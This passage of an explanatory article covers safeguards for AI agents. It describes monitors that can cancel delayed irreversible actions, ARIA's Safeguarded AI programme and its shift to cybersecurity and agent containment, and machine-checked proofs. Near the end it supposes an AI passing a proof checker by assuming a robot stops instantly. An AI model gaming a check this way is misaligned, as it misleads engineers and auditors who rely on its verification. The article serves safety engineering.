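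For the software agent, stopping isn't always safe, since an interrupted database update can leave half of an order recorded. The company can create a fallback by delaying irreversible actions. For example, it can hold every email for ten minutes so that the monitor can cancel it before it goes out.

### Cheap proofs

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a large attempt to put these ideas into practice, and its aims have changed since it began in 2024. It first aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have many of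 the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from that plan to its open-source tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing ones continue. It now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, out of a total of £59 million. One of their aims is to contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann, who now directs it, thinks timely international agreement on the original scheme is less likely than before.

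ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But ARIA now focuses on systems for which a trusted reference model is easiest to get. It asks applicants for machine-checked security proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Such proofs don't show whether those assumptions hold where the software runs.

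In an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, software verified with proofs of this kind withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for the proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. AI can now take over much of that effort, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, separate program checks every step of the finished proof. Engineers can therefore prove more properties and repeat the proofs after each update.

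The checker doesn't test whether the model is realistic, so an AI that has to deliver both a model and a proof could pass by assuming that the robot stops instantly. Ammann writes that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

Proofs that are quick to run can at least help engineers decide what to audit. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes whenever a worker comes within 2.5 metres. An engineer can repeat the proof with weaker and weaker brakes and find that it fails when the robot slows by less than 1.32 metres per second every second. The audit can then measure whether the robot brakes at least that hard on the warehouse's own floor, with worn tyres and a full load.
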